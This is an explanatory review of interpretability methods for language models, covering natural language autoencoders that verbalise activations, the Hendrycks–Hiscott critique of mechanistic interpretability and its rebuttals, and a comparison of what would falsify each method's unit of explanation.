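A list of words can't express "the user probably speaks Russian as a first language". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train language models to write such descriptions. Their method uses two networks, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of one token's embedding and writes a description z. The reconstructor, which has only the model's earlier layers, reads z and tries to produce h again. Training reduces the error

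‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

Copies of the model initially wrote nonsense because they had never received a middle-layer activation as input, so the researchers first trained both networks on summaries of the text that had produced each activation. The reconstructions then explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance, and further training raised this to between 60 and 80 percent.

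A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true or even readable, since the two networks could in principle develop a private code. Initial training on summaries and a penalty on large changes to the verbaliser's writing keep the descriptions in normal language. But the descriptions sometimes contain false details. For example, one might name a particular king when the input text mentions only his dynasty.

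Such errors probably occur because they have little effect on the reconstruction. If the reconstructor produces similar vectors for "a text about this dynasty" and "a text about one of its kings", inventing the king barely changes the reconstruction error. It could even reduce it, if the king's name conveys the period better than a vague phrase does. So a good reconstruction isn't evidence for every sentence in the description.

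Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme of a description is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. It is easy to check claims about the text the model has read, but the most useful claims are about what the model has inferred or plans to do, and these need other evidence.

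One way to get this evidence is to edit the description. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a line about a carrot, ending in "grab it", that Lindsey and colleagues had used to study planned rhymes. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then reconstructed one activation from the original description and another from the edited one. When they added the difference between the two to the model's own activation, the model ended the next line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some completions were odd, such as "a mouse in a house of a cat". The description therefore captured something that affects the rhyme, but because the researchers changed several words together, the test can't show that each sentence was accurate.

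In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers followed this clue and found confirmation in the training data, which contained faulty examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

### Starting from the top

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the search for specific neurons and circuits rests on the flawed assumption that a model's reasoning consists of steps people can grasp. They compare language models to the weather and the brain, which have huge numbers of parts with many weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists don't track single molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron.

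They also point out that the weights of a large model take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, we probably wouldn't have needed such a large model. We can shorten an explanation by leaving out unusual cases, but those are often the cases that matter for safety.

Their third argument is the field's record of disappointing results. Saliency maps, which highlight the important parts of an image, barely changed when researchers set some of a network's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset and a different one on another. Researchers took months to find a group of components for one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and the components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind gave sparse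 autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which finds activity patterns for high-level traits such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens those patterns. They point out that models often keep most of their behaviour when whole layers are removed, which suggests to them that the overall organisation matters more than any one part.

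Researchers who look for mechanisms can answer some of these objections. Olah's comparison with software addresses the argument about size, because people can understand one function of a large program even if they can't summarise the whole program in a paragraph. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly hope to explain small parts first and combine the explanations later. Mechanisms can also reveal unusual cases, as when Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from a circuit that their model would close brackets wrongly in long lists. And small parts can matter even if a model can survive the loss of a layer, since disabling 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B destroyed most of its ability to add.

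These answers work better for particular behaviours than for whole models. Gao and colleagues' circuit came from a small model trained to be easy to interpret, and Bushnaq and colleagues accept that a short description will miss rare cases. Seiller's counting argument supports the worry that most large programs have no short explanation.

The top-down approach also has problems. In practice, it often relies on steering vectors, which can fail on some inputs or affect related traits, and researchers then need to look inside the model to find out why. Williams and colleagues hold that no single level of description is the correct one, which seems more reasonable than giving up on either approach. The argument about the field's record is stronger, but it dates from May 2025. Since then, natural language autoencoders have helped find a fault in a production model's training data, though without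 identifying any circuit.

### What would show that a unit is wrong?

The four approaches differ in what they treat as the basic unit, and so in what would count as evidence against it.

| Approach | Unit | Evidence against the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter decomposition | A piece of a weight matrix | Weakening pieces labelled as unneeded changes the output |
| Jacobian lens | A vector for one word | A swap has no effect on reasoning that should use the word, or works equally well outside the J-space |
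| Natural language autoencoder | A statement in a description | Deleting or reversing the statement makes no difference to the reconstruction or to the model's behaviour |
| Representation engineering | An activity pattern for a trait | Changing the pattern fails on new inputs or changes unrelated traits |

Parameter decomposition has the most demanding test, and the current version fails it if the search is long enough. For the Jacobian lens, a failed swap could mean that the model doesn't use the concept, or only that the model's vector for it doesn't match any single word. The prose descriptions are the hardest to refute, because a vague statement can be partly right. Representation engineering is easy to test on behaviour, but a successful test doesn't show what the pattern represents. For example, a pattern that makes a model more honest might represent caution.

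Agreement between methods can help when a single test is inconclusive. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of a planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku using transcoder features. The Jacobian lens showed a planned rhyme in a couplet about a soldier marching into the night. Replacing "fight" with "light" at the start of the second line changed the ending, including the word before the rhyme, from "coming fight" to "morning light". The edited descriptions also suggest a planned rhyme in Opus 4.6. Three methods with such different units are unlikely to all show a planned rhyme where none exists. The evidence would be stronger if researchers applied all three to the same model and poems and found the same location and timing for the plan.
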